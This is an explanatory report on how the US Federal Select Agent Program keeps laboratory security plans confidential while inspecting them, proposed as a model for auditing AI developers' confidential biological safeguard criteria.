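# Federal Select Agent Program inspections as a model for auditing AI developers' confidential biological safeguards

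## What is the Federal Select Agent Program, and why compare it with AI safeguards?

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the American laboratories that hold some of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Two federal agencies run it jointly. One is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the other is a branch of the Department of Agriculture (USDA) called the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). With narrow exceptions, an organisation needs the program's certificate before it may possess, use or transfer these materials. To get and keep the certificate, it must put its precautions in writing and let federal inspectors check them.

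A good laboratory security plan describes the locks, the alarms, the people with access and the procedure when something goes wrong. This is roughly what a thief would want to know, so publishing the plan would destroy part of its value. But if no outsider reads it, the laboratory's neighbours cannot tell whether it is poor, years out of date or ignored by the staff. The United States keeps the plans from the public and has government inspectors judge them on the public's behalf. Developers of AI models now face much the same problem with the rules that decide which biological questions their models refuse to answer, so this report looks closely at how well the laboratory inspections work.

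### Select agents and Tier 1 agents

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a public federal list because it could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. There are now 63, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page, and officials review the list at least every two years. Examples include ricin, a poison from castor beans; foot-and-mouth disease virus, which endangers livestock; and *Ralstonia solanacearum*, a bacterium that makes plants wilt.

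The 2002 law behind the present list requires officials to consider how exposure to a human pathogen affects people, how contagious it is and by what route it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The first list under that law appeared in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), an interim rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department. Officials explained their choices in the rule. They left out yellow fever virus because an effective vaccine existed, and aflatoxins, which moulds produce, because their acute toxicity was too low to threaten mass casualties. One commenter argued that monkeypox virus should be removed because people do not catch it easily, but officials kept it, citing its similarity to smallpox and reports of infection passing along chains of several patients. The government thus debates publicly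 which organisms are dangerous, but keeps secret how they are protected in a particular building.

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the human-health regulations as of August 2026, also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Most of the rules do not apply to small amounts of toxin. The cut-off depends on potency, and for each investigator it is 1,000 milligrams of ricin but only 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin. HHS may exclude a weakened strain if it finds that the strain poses no severe threat. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the find, keeps the sample secure, and transfers or destroys it by a deadline, usually seven days.

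Some select agents are designated Tier 1, which means officials judge them to present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, with the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating damage to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. A laboratory with even one Tier 1 agent has to meet extra security requirements. Smallpox virus, Ebola virus and *Bacillus anthracis*, the anthrax bacterium, are all Tier 1, but ricin is not. Nipah virus was not Tier 1 on the list in force at the end of 2024 but has since been added to the tier.

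### Origins

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained three vials of the plague bacterium by mail order. He had misrepresented his reasons for buying them and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. At the time, laboratories that transferred human pathogens within the United States did not have to register or tell the federal government, and they had few safety requirements to follow (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023).

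Congress responded with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required HHS to list dangerous agents and register the facilities that transferred them. The resulting rule took effect on 15 April 1997. It covered sending and receiving agents, which was how Harris had obtained his plague, but not laboratories that kept a pathogen and never shipped it.

Congress closed that gap after someone sent four letters containing anthrax through the US Postal Service in October 2001. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Decontaminating the exposed offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* page. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred certain people from access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 regulated possession and use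 as well as transfer, and gave USDA powers over animal and plant agents comparable to those of HHS over human ones. The new rules took effect on 7 February 2003, and laboratories had until 12 November of that year to complete their registration.

The 2003 change matters most for any comparison with AI because it brought in inspectors. According to the program, CDC's oversight was "more hands-off" until the joint program began active inspections. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to sort the select agents by risk. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) put the top tier, Tier 1, into effect and added duties such as assessing people before they get access to a Tier 1 agent.

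### Two agencies and three plans

CDC regulates agents that endanger people, and APHIS regulates those that endanger animals or plants. Both regulate "overlap" agents that endanger people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium. Each registered entity (an organisation that holds a certificate) deals with a single lead agency so that it doesn't have to correspond with both. An entity with overlap agents or a mixed collection can choose its lead agency. In 2024, CDC was the lead agency for 193 entities and APHIS for 37, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. Fifty of these entities came under both agencies because they also held agents that only the other agency regulates.

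An entity must appoint a Responsible Official, who ensures that it follows the rules and must be physically present at the site; supervision by telephone or video is not enough. Everyone with access to a select agent needs federal approval, which requires an FBI records check and lapses after three years. The entity's registration certificate also lasts at most three years and covers only one location and the agents and activities it lists. A university that wants to add a room, an agent or a new line of research must request approval first.

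Each entity also has to keep three written plans, and to submit current versions when it registers, when it renews and whenever officials ask:

- The **security plan** is there to prevent unauthorised access, theft, loss and release. It must start from a risk assessment of the particular site, and it covers matters as different as inventory control, computer access, lost keys, cleaning staff and unexpected packages. The entity has to review it every year and test it with a drill or exercise at least as often.
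- The **biosafety plan** is about protecting staff, the public and the environment from exposure. It describes the hazards of each agent, the protective equipment and containment that staff use, and the methods by which they disinfect or destroy contaminated material.
- The **incident response plan** sets out what people do after a theft, loss or release. Under eCFR's *Incident response* section, the entity must keep this one in the workplace, where employees can read it.

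Much of what these plans must achieve is public. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a site with Tier 1 agents needs at least three security barriers, and guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they come. A site with smallpox virus needs at least four barriers, including a perimeter fence, and anyone with unescorted access to the virus needs a Top Secret clearance. The public cannot see how a given laboratory meets these minimums, because a federal statute restricts disclosure of that information.

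The published minimums also leave some questions open. The security plan must be "sufficient to safeguard" the agents and give protection in proportion to the risk, and an entity may replace several of the standard precautions with its own if they are at least as secure. The regulations give no numerical test for whether a plan is sufficient or a substitute is as secure. Someone with access to the site and its records has to judge that, and the public can't see the plan or the building.

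### Size and membership

At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered entities, and 8,902 people were approved to handle select agents. Just over half of the entities (119) were registered for Tier 1 agents, a share that has stayed around 50% since 2015.

Academic institutions made up 36% of the entities, state and local government laboratories 29%, companies 17%, federal bodies 13% and private non-profits 5%. The inspectors therefore deal with university departments, drug makers and other parts of their own government. Most entities (181) had approval to work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of laboratory containment, and eight had approval for level 4, the highest.

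The program has far fewer sites than when it began, but more approved people. The number of registered entities fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 327 ten years later, while the number of approved people rose from 7,636 in 2003–2004 to 8,902 now. There were about 15 approved people per entity at the start, and there are nearly 39 now. That is only an average, and some people are approved at more than one site, but the work is clearly concentrated in fewer, larger places than before.

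These appear to be the latest full counts. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) issued its report on 2024 in September 2025, and CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance* fact sheet still used the figure of 230 in February 2026. In June 2026, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published a summary of how promptly it issued inspection reports in 2025. The number of entities may well have fallen since 2024. Five agents came off the list on 16 January 2025, according to the program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Three of them were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, and these had been the most commonly registered agents among the entities that CDC leads. A laboratory that held nothing else on the list no longer needs a certificate.

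### The same problem in AI models

Developers of AI models use biological safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous biological help. A developer may train the model to refuse, restrict who can use it, or add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags the dangerous ones. All of these depend on the developer's safeguard criteria, its detailed rules for which biological requests to block, which to allow and which to refer for review. Some decisions are easy, such as allowing a student's question about how vaccines work or blocking a request for help in making a virus spread faster. Others are hard because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask nearly the same thing. Criteria that are too loose lead to misses, which are dangerous requests that get through, and criteria that are too strict lead to false blocks, which are legitimate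 requests that the model refuses. The argument for keeping the details private is that someone who knew the exact criteria could word a dangerous request to get past them, and a list of the techniques that most worry a developer could itself help an attacker.

Outside checks on this kind of confidential material have barely begun. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produced a risk report with a chemical and biological section. Andrew Liu of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio called a review of the unredacted section "the first of its kind" in a notice in *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a biosecurity news round-up from Homeland Security News Wire. SecureBio is not a regulator and has no power to enter a company or order changes, whereas a laboratory that holds anthrax must accept visits from the program to keep its certificate.

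Inspectors with powers like the program's might be able to do the same job for AI safeguard criteria by reading them in confidence, finding out whether they work, ordering corrections, and giving the public an assurance worth having. Whether they could depends on how good the laboratory inspections have been, and on whether an inspector can judge rules about language as well as a laboratory's physical security.

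## What stays secret, and who can still see it?

A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), keeps laboratories' security plans from the public by limiting what agencies may release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It is part of *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the section of the U.S. Code under which HHS regulates select agents. The information is not classified, and HHS's public notice about the database of registered laboratories, *SORN 09-20-0170*, lists the system as "Unclassified".

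FOIA has three parts, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) explains. Agencies must publish their general rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They must also put some records online without waiting for a request, including final decisions in individual cases and records that people often ask for. They must give other records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers information that another statute, such as section 262a(h), specifically protects.

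### What agencies may not release

The subsection forbids federal agencies to release five kinds of material under FOIA:

- (A) Registration and transfer documents. Agencies must also withhold information taken from these documents if it would reveal who a registered entity is, where it is or which agents it has. Entities submit their security plans when they register, so this clause may well cover the plans too.
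- (B) The national database of entities and their agents, and any other compilation that gives details of particular sites.
- (C) Any part of a record that reveals the security measures at a particular site or for a particular shipment. This clause protects security plans most directly. It applies only to the revealing part, so an agency cannot use it to withhold a long document because one page describes the locks.
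- (D) Notices of a theft, loss or release.
- (E) Any part of an inspection report that identifies the entity, its location or its agents, if the agency finds that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

Clause (D) requires an agency to withhold the whole notice of a spill, however old or minor, without finding that its release would do any harm. Under clause (E), the agency withholds only the identifying parts of an inspection report, and only after finding that releasing them would be dangerous. As the clause is written, an agency could black out the name, the address and the agents and release what the inspectors found wrong with the ventilation. It would still have to remove anything about locks and alarms under clause (C), and it might be able to withhold more under FOIA's other exemptions, which Congress left in place.

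The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*, an archived page from the program's website, reproduces a parallel provision for the agents that USDA regulates. Under that provision, the agency must find a danger to animal or plant health before it withholds the identifying parts of an inspection report.

The ban applies to HHS, USDA and the departments of Justice and Transportation. It also applies to any federal agency that gets the information from one of those four, holds a registration itself, or funds work with select agents and receives the information from the laboratory. Congress backdated the ban to 24 April 1996, the date of the earlier law on transfers, so that it also covered papers filed under the first rules. Agencies do not seem to have cited it often, at least in its early years. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, a page in a collection of FOIA refusals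 from 2008 and 2009, lists 20 uses by HHS and five by the Department of Defense.

The public can learn that a facility made a serious mistake without learning which facility it was. In 2017, John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents called The Black Vault, asked for all the annual reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases. CDC (2017) sent him 38 pages with some information removed under section 262a(h). In the report on 2008, officials described a cow that tested positive for brucellosis in a healthy herd next to a research herd, but the report does not name the facility. USDA and HHS suspended the facility's research, and USDA fined it $425,000.

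### What stays open

Congress wrote several limits on the ban into the subsection. Agencies keep any existing duty to release other information, including general security policies and summary statistics on registrations, refusals and inspections. This does not oblige them to publish anything new, but the program does publish the agent list, the regulations, annual statistics, and CDC and APHIS's *Security Plan Guidance* (2017), which explains the security regulation to laboratories part by part.

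The Federal Select Agent Program also publishes its inspectors' checklists. It lists 37 on its *Preparing for Inspection* page, which it describes as current. They cover subjects such as training, record-keeping, toxins and the different levels of containment, and the program bases them on the regulations and on national standards for laboratory safety.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Security* prints the text of the regulation next to a list of things to look for, each with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable" and a space for comments. In one item, the inspector must decide whether the entity assesses the suitability of its staff, before and after they get access, "as described in plan". The blank checklist is public, but only someone who has the plan can answer that item. Once information is entered, the form becomes "Sensitive Select Agent Information",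 according to a note on it, and access to it is restricted.

The main feature of this arrangement is that the standard is public and only its application to a particular laboratory is secret. Anyone who thinks 15 minutes is too long to wait for guards can present evidence and try to get the regulation changed. Laboratories know before an inspection what the inspectors will look for. Because inspectors work from published rules, outsiders know roughly which requirements a laboratory has met when it passes, but they can't find out whether a particular laboratory has passed or what inspectors saw there.

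Inspectors still have to decide what the vaguer rules mean in practice, such as the one that a plan must be "sufficient". If they accept an unusual lock at one site and reject it at another, their reasons go into records that outsiders mostly cannot read. Over time, those records may come to hold part of the real standard. An outsider still learns much more from the published rules than from a bare assurance that inspectors were satisfied.

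The ban also does not stop officials from warning people. If an agent escapes from a laboratory's containment area and HHS finds that it threatens public health or safety, the department must take steps to notify the relevant state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public.

### Inspectors, auditors and Congress

Inspectors have the widest access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*, a laboratory must let them in without prior notice and let them copy any records about its regulated work. A laboratory cannot negotiate more secrecy than the law provides by asking inspectors to sign a confidentiality agreement, as some organisations ask visitors to do. In a notice of April 2019, the Program reminded Responsible Officials that its inspectors will not sign one, or any document that releases the laboratory from liability.

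The subsection does not keep the records from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, or from inspectors general, who are independent auditors and investigators inside federal departments, because neither depends on FOIA for access. *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the HHS inspector general's office (HHS OIG), examines how laboratories report incidents to CDC. In another review, HHS OIG studied laboratories' self-inspections and asked CDC's inspectors what they thought of them. HHS OIG published both reports, so the public can learn something about the quality of oversight without seeing the confidential records.

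Congress can see everything the subsection protects, because the subsection gives no authority to withhold information from Congress or any of its committees or subcommittees. But a committee has to know what to ask for, and the information it routinely receives is much less detailed. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) sorts the incidents of 2020 by cause and names no laboratories. Judicial Watch, a group that often sues for government records, obtained that report under FOIA, so the public could read much the same account as Congress.

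In December 2022 Congress required faster notice of thefts, losses and releases at federal laboratories. HHS must notify the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce within 72 hours of receiving a report of one. A laboratory that reports late therefore also delays the notice to Congress. The notice must name the laboratory and describe what happened, without compromising national security. Within another 14 days HHS must tell the committees what it is doing about any threat to public health, and how it will review the event and prevent another.

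The same amendment expanded the annual report, which previously had to give only the number and nature of the notices HHS had received. HHS must now also describe how it responded to the incidents and report any gaps in how consistently laboratories apply safety and security practices. This yearly summary is still all that the law requires HHS to send Congress about most laboratories, because the 72-hour rule does not cover universities, companies or state laboratories.

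Military laboratories come under a further rule, the U.S. Code's *Congressional notification of biological select agent and toxin theft, loss, or release*. The Department of Defense must tell the congressional defense committees which agent was involved, the estimated quantity, where the event happened and, for a release, how many people it may have exposed. Until December 2023 it had 15 days to do so. Congress then extended the deadline to 45 days, a year after asking federal laboratories in general for faster notice of the same kinds of event. It also limited reportable releases to those that get past the outer layer of containment into the environment or expose workers in a way that threatens public safety.

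The table shows who can see what. "On request" means that the subsection gives an agency no grounds to refuse, although other laws may limit access in some cases.

| Document | Public | Inspector | Congress | GAO | Inspector general | The entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent list, regulations, guidance, blank checklists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security plan | No | Yes | On request | On request | On request | Its own |
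| Registration and transfer documents | No | Yes | On request | On request | On request | Its own |
| National database | Totals only | Yes | On request | On request | On request | Not other entities' details |
| Completed checklist or inspection report | Parts at most | Yes | On request | On request | On request | Its own |
| Notice of theft, loss or release | No | Yes | On request; separate notices for federal and military laboratories | On request | On request | Its own |
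| Annual report on thefts, losses and releases | Through FOIA, with some parts removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same as the public |

### Public universities and state law

The "public" column describes records held by federal agencies. A state university also keeps its own copies, and state law determines whether it must release them. Section 262a(h) still names only federal agencies and applies only to releases under the federal act.

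Two rulings from Texas show how much difference this can make. The first arose when Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a group critical of biodefence research, asked Texas A&M University for records about certain research. The university tried to withhold parts of them under a state homeland security law. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2007-01189* (2007) let the university withhold the specific locations of dangerous agents and some personal details of its staff, but required it to release general descriptions of what its laboratories contained.

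The second request, to the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston (UTMB), was for material transfer agreements, the contracts under which laboratories send each other research samples. UTMB stored and distributed viruses under a contract with the National Institutes of Health. It argued that state law did not apply because its employees were acting as federal agents when they sent out the viruses. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2009-02951A* (2009) rejected this argument because the contract stated that UTMB was not a federal agent. It also rejected UTMB's objection that some of the agreements had confidentiality clauses, since a public body in Texas cannot use a contract to override the state's records law. The University of Pittsburgh, a party to one agreement, claimed trade secrets but gave no specific evidence of harm.

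UTMB had to release everything the request covered except the locations of select agents. A federal agency such as CDC would have had to withhold any official transfer documents it held for the same kind of shipment, so Texans could get some information from the university that CDC was forbidden to release.

Neither ruling applied section 262a(h), and each was limited to the records in dispute. Both are old, and other states may protect more records, for instance by adopting the federal restrictions as their own. State records laws generally do not cover companies or private universities. How much the public can learn about a laboratory therefore depends partly on who owns it and which state it is in.

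### The case for secrecy, and what it can hide

Like security plans, the national database would help a thief, because it would show which laboratories to target. Even a notice of a loss could help, since it might reveal that a site holds a certain pathogen and has trouble keeping count of it. Confidentiality may also make laboratories more willing to report their mistakes, because a report that goes only to the government is less embarrassing than one in the newspaper.

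It is doubtful how much confidentiality encourages reporting, though. Federal law already barred CDC from releasing incident notices in 2006. Yet Texas A&M did not report an exposure from that year until April 2007, after persistent inquiries from the Sunshine Project, according to the Texas Observer (2007). This is not a perfect test, because a state university could not count on complete secrecy. Still, an outsider's records request prompted a report to CDC that the confidential system had not produced by itself.

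Keeping a laboratory's name secret makes theft harder, but it also protects laboratories that do their job badly. A laboratory that is fined may not lose students, donors or research partners if nobody learns its name, and people living nearby cannot press it to improve. CDC and APHIS decide whether naming a laboratory in an inspection report would be dangerous. Officials may decide honestly, but they have a conflict of interest because the report might also reveal that their own inspectors missed something.

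The argument for secrecy is strongest for security measures, because the details would help an attacker, and much weaker for old notices of accidental releases. Most of the releases that registered laboratories reported in 2020 involved problems such as equipment failures, spills and needle sticks, and descriptions of such accidents are of little use to a thief. Congress could have required agencies to treat these notices like inspection reports, removing the name and location where disclosure would be dangerous and releasing the rest.

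## How does an inspection work, from the security plan to a suspended registration?

Inspections are part of a cycle that repeats at least every three years, the longest a certificate can last. A laboratory applies, submits its plans, gets its certificate, is inspected at intervals, and then repeats most of these steps to renew. If inspectors find problems, the consequences range from a request for correction to loss of the certificate.

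### From application to renewal

An organisation applies on APHIS/CDC Form 1, which describes its rooms, the agents it wants to hold, the scientists in charge and their proposed work. It also submits its three plans. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the Department of Justice checks the organisation, its proposed Responsible Official, and anyone who owns at least half of a company or manages its work with select agents. Government bodies and accredited public universities are exempt from the checks on the organisation and its owners, but their Responsible Officials must still be checked.

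Officials may then inspect the premises before they issue a certificate, but the regulation doesn't require it. At this stage, inspectors can try the locks and read the plans, but they can't watch anyone work with a select agent, because the laboratory usually has no right to hold one yet. Once the laboratory has the certificate, it must follow the rules for every agent listed there, including any it has not yet acquired.

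For any later change, such as a new room, the Responsible Official applies for an amendment, and officials can ask for updated plans or another inspection before approving it. If the Responsible Official leaves, the laboratory must notify its agency immediately and can keep working with select agents only if it appoints a federally approved replacement.

Before the certificate expires, the laboratory submits its current plans and has a renewal inspection, the most thorough routine visit.

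### Six types of inspection

In a presentation on its 2023 inspections, the Federal Select Agent Program divided them into six types. Its *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), training slides for Responsible Officials, explains what inspectors review in renewal, verification and compliance inspections. It also explains what they review in visits to "new space", which seem to correspond to what the program now calls amendment assessments.

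| Type | When it happens | What inspectors look at |
|---|---|---|
| New registration | Before the first certificate | The premises and whatever records exist |
| Amendment assessment | When a laboratory wants to change its registration | For a new room, the room itself and the updated plans |
| Verification | Between renewals | All the registered space, past corrections and some of the records |
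| Renewal | At least every three years | All the registered space and the records |
| Maximum containment | Every year | Laboratories at biosafety level 4 |
| Compliance | When there is a particular problem | The problem and what the laboratory did about it |

The number of verification visits depends mainly on risk. CDC gives each of its entities a "complexity score", which takes into account the entity's size, whether it actually has any agents, how dangerous they are and whether any are Tier 1. The score also takes into account the entity's compliance record and the kind of work it does, such as infecting animals or growing an agent on a large scale. An entity that scores 100 or more is likely to get a visit every year between renewals. One that scores less is likely to get only one, so the average gap between its inspections is about 18 months. APHIS inspects all its entities every year.

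The presentation lists the scoring criteria but not how many points each is worth. An outsider can see roughly why a large laboratory with anthrax gets more visits than a small one with ricin, but can't tell how much a bad inspection would raise a laboratory's score.

### Announced, unannounced and remote visits

The regulations allow inspectors to enter without notice and copy records (42 CFR 73.18). Refusing them access is a serious violation under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a public guide to how the program grades and responds to problems. A laboratory that refuses without a reasonable justification can have its registration suspended.

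The program announces many of its visits well ahead. It may contact the Responsible Official about dates up to six months before a renewal inspection. A month or two before the visit, the lead inspector and the Responsible Official start planning it, including which documents to review and which staff to interview. In the last few weeks they settle the agenda, and the laboratory starts uploading its documents to eFSAP, the program's secure information system.

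On-site verification visits may be unannounced. In that case, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, the lead inspector contacts the Responsible Official on the day of the inspection or the day before. With a day's notice, a laboratory could put a padlock back on a freezer, but it could not install a security barrier or hold the drills it skipped last year.

Some warning is useful because inspectors need an escort and the right protective equipment, and some laboratories require proof of vaccinations or a tuberculosis test before they let anyone in. Form 1 has a section for these entry requirements, so that a team can look them up before an unannounced inspection.

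Some inspections are remote, and the program always announces these. Outside renewal, CDC mostly uses them for laboratories that only store agents or that have registered but don't possess any. A hybrid inspection starts remotely and ends with a visit that may be unannounced. Remote inspection makes sense for reading a plan or checking a training record, but it is a poor way to find out whether a door closes properly, since the inspector sees only what the laboratory chooses to show.

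### What the security plan must contain

42 CFR 73.11 requires a site risk assessment. In their guidance on it, CDC and APHIS describe risk as a combination of threat (who might try to steal or release an agent), vulnerability (how likely they would be to succeed) and consequence (how much harm would follow). The laboratory can express these in numbers or in words, as long as its method relates them accurately. It should consider its own employees as well as outsiders, because an employee may already know what is in the freezer and how to get past the alarm.

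The plan must then provide "graded protection", meaning precautions that match the risk of the agent and of the work. The guidance generally treats a single diagnostic specimen as low risk if the laboratory does not culture it. Growing only as much of an agent as an experiment needs is moderate risk. Large or highly purified quantities are high risk, and so is work that infects animals or turns the agent into an aerosol. Two laboratories with the same bacterium can therefore have very different plans that are both adequate.

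No plan removes all the risk, and the laboratory's leaders decide how much of it to accept. Under the guidance, they should document which risks they have not dealt with and why. An inspector can use that record to challenge their decisions, but it might also be the part of the plan most useful to a thief.

Paragraph (c) of the regulation lists what the written plan must describe, such as the procedure for changing locks after someone leaves or for removing a suspicious person. Paragraph (d) lists what the laboratory itself must do. It must keep people without federal approval away from the agents, escort cleaners and repair workers who might otherwise reach them, stop staff from sharing keycards, and secure its freezers.

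Computers get their own set of requirements because they may control the doors and hold the inventory. The plan must provide for:

- isolating outside connections to security systems, or allowing only authorised users through them;
- limiting each user to the files and equipment that their job requires, and changing this when the job changes;
- protecting the systems against viruses and other malicious software;
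- installing updates regularly;
- keeping the site secure if the access controls, cameras or record systems fail.

A laboratory must also carry out a complete inventory audit of the affected agents when it moves a collection, when a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. In an emergency move, such as after a freezer breaks down, the guidance allows staff to count full racks and confirm a smaller number of individual vials. If the vials are in tamper-evident containers, staff may count the containers.

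For Tier 1 agents, the plan must cover the people who have access in more detail. The laboratory assesses their suitability before giving them access and continues to monitor them afterwards. Staff must report anything that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely. The guidance suggests monitoring staff through performance reviews and criminal record checks, and says they should be able to report colleagues anonymously.

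The building has to meet higher standards too. Monitoring of at least one of the three barriers must detect intruders at night and in bad weather, and the last barrier must admit only approved people. An alarm system must cover the laboratory whenever nobody is there, and the people monitoring the system must be able to interpret an alarm and call for help. If the site's locks need electricity, the plan must explain how the site stays secure during a power cut.

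### How inspectors test the plan

Inspectors have to examine both the security plan and whether staff follow it, because a laboratory can have an excellent plan that its staff ignore. An inspector can often tick "yes" on the security checklist lines based on paragraph (c) after finding the right passage in the plan, but the lines based on paragraph (d) require evidence of what people do.

The checklist gives inspectors less help than its length suggests. In most lines, the "Observation" column repeats the regulation almost word for word, even for the vague requirement that the plan be "sufficient".

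Inspectors can check what a laboratory actually does by comparing its records. For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record the strain, the freezer, who took material out and when they returned it. It must also log everyone who enters an area with select agents, including the time and the name of any escort. If the storage record shows that a researcher took out a vial on a day when the entry log doesn't show her entering the area, at least one of the records is wrong.

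The laboratory must keep its records for three years, so an inspector at a renewal can review the certificate's whole term. Inspectors can also ask for material the laboratory produced for other purposes, such as notebooks and the minutes of its biosafety committee. A laboratory would find it harder to make all of these look compliant than to rewrite its security plan.

Interviews can show whether staff know the procedures, such as what to do if they lose a keycard. Before an announced inspection, though, the Responsible Official and the lead inspector discuss whom to interview, and the chosen staff have time to prepare. The walk-through is harder to rehearse because inspectors can see how the rooms are used, including things nobody thought to mention.

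### One rule, from the plan to the correction

The rule on freezers is a simple example. Under 42 CFR 73.11(d)(3), a laboratory must secure any freezer, refrigerator, cabinet or other container holding a select agent against unauthorised access. The regulation gives card access systems and lock boxes as examples, and CDC and APHIS say that physical locks, keycards or biometric devices are typical ways to comply. The matching line of the Federal Select Agent Program's security checklist repeats the rule.

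A hypothetical university laboratory studies *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, which is a select agent but not a Tier 1 agent. According to its security plan, the vials are in a padlocked freezer in a room with a card reader. Five researchers have federal approval, each has a key, and the manager keeps a spare in a safe. The inspector reads the plan before the visit and sees nothing wrong with it.

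During the walk-through, the inspector finds the freezer locked and asks a researcher to open it. The researcher takes a key from an unlocked drawer next to the freezer, explaining that people kept leaving their keys at home. The inspector also checks the list of people whose cards open the room and finds two technicians from another project who come in to use a centrifuge. Neither has federal approval, and the entry log shows no escort.

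The technicians say they have never opened the freezer, which may well be true. But under the regulations, anyone who can get hold of a select agent has access to it, whether or not they ever do. The inspector marks "no" on the freezer line and describes the drawer in the comments. The technicians' access also violates the rule that only approved people may have it.

To correct this, the laboratory could cancel the technicians' cards and move the centrifuge. It should replace the padlock, since someone could have copied the key, and it might fit a card reader to the freezer so that nobody needs a key. It would then revise the plan to describe the new arrangement, train the researchers in it and send the program evidence of the changes. It should also count the vials, and if it can't account for one, it has to report the loss.

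A verification inspection includes a review of past corrections, so the next inspector should look at the freezer again.

Someone who had read only the plan would have passed this laboratory, and a remote inspection might have passed it too. Even on site, the inspector depended partly on luck, because the researcher could have had her own key in her pocket that day. In that case, the inspector could still have found a problem in the list of cards, but only by comparing it with the list of approved people.

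### What the laboratory must check and report itself

Inspectors spend only a few days at a laboratory in most years, so the rules also require the laboratory to inspect itself. Every year the Responsible Official must ensure that someone inspects each room where the laboratory uses or stores select agents. The laboratory must document the results, correct any problems and document the corrections.

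The Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* (2018) says that these internal inspections should cover how the laboratory carries out its biosafety and security plans, whether it is ready for an incident, and whether its staff have had their annual training. On security, the person inspecting should check that the barriers and equipment work, that the inventory is accurate, that nobody follows a colleague through a door without using their own card, and that everyone with access still needs it. The Responsible Official can use the program's checklists and may check either the whole inventory or a sample.

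In the invented laboratory, an internal inspection should have found the technicians' cards months earlier. Internal inspectors know the building and its routines much better than a visitor does. But they are checking their colleagues, and federal inspectors can read what they write, so they may be tempted to fix a problem without recording it.

Most laboratories seem to carry out these inspections. HHS OIG reviewed 21 entities, and 18 reported inspecting all the relevant areas every year from 2013 to 2015. CDC had already found nearly all the failures at the other three.

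Staff who don't trust their managers can report safety or security concerns anonymously to two hotlines, run by the inspectors general of HHS and USDA. The Responsible Official must give staff the contact details for both, and the laboratory must document that this happened. Staff can report problems that an inspector would be unlikely to see, such as colleagues who follow the rules only when visitors are expected.

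The laboratory must report three kinds of event immediately by telephone, fax or email:

- A theft is the unauthorised removal of an agent.
- A loss is a failure to account for an agent. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Compliance Infographics* attribute the vast majority of reported losses to record-keeping problems.
- A release is an exposure at work, such as a needle stick or an animal bite, or an escape from the primary containment, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet.

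The laboratory must also report a theft or loss to the appropriate law enforcement agencies, even if it finds the material or knows who took it. The first report must state the agent, the estimated quantity, the place and the time. For a release, it must also state how many people may have been exposed and what action has been taken. The laboratory then has seven calendar days to submit a full account on APHIS/CDC Form 3.

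The program refers every reported loss to the FBI. After a release, it helps the laboratory work out what went wrong and may visit to confirm that the laboratory has fixed the problem. Even laboratories without a certificate must report releases, such as a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample and spills it.

### The inspection report

After a visit, the inspectors review their notes and the documents they collected, then decide which observations are departures from the regulations and how severe each one is. When necessary, they consult the program's leaders and lawyers so that different inspectors interpret the rules consistently. They then send the report to the laboratory through eFSAP.

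The Federal Select Agent Program aims to issue the final report within 30 business days, counted from the Monday after the inspection ends. If a violation needs urgent action, it aims to send a separate notice within 10 business days. The program says it shares significant safety and security findings with the laboratory immediately.

The Federal Select Agent Program sorts findings into three levels of severity. The examples in this table all concern security and come from a version of its guide dated October 2020:

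| Severity | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign that the laboratory needs systemic improvement | An unapproved person had access to an agent; a Tier 1 agent lacked its three barriers |
| Moderate | A potential threat that is likely to affect safety or security if the laboratory does not correct it | Someone could get past a false ceiling without special tools; the laboratory did not audit the inventory after a principal investigator left |
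| Low | Unlikely to be an immediate threat, but below a safe and secure standard | The laboratory did not hold its annual drill; its plan said too little about physical security |

Judging by these examples, the key in the drawer could well be a serious finding, because it gave unapproved technicians access to the agent. It would probably have been less serious if only the five approved researchers could have entered the room.

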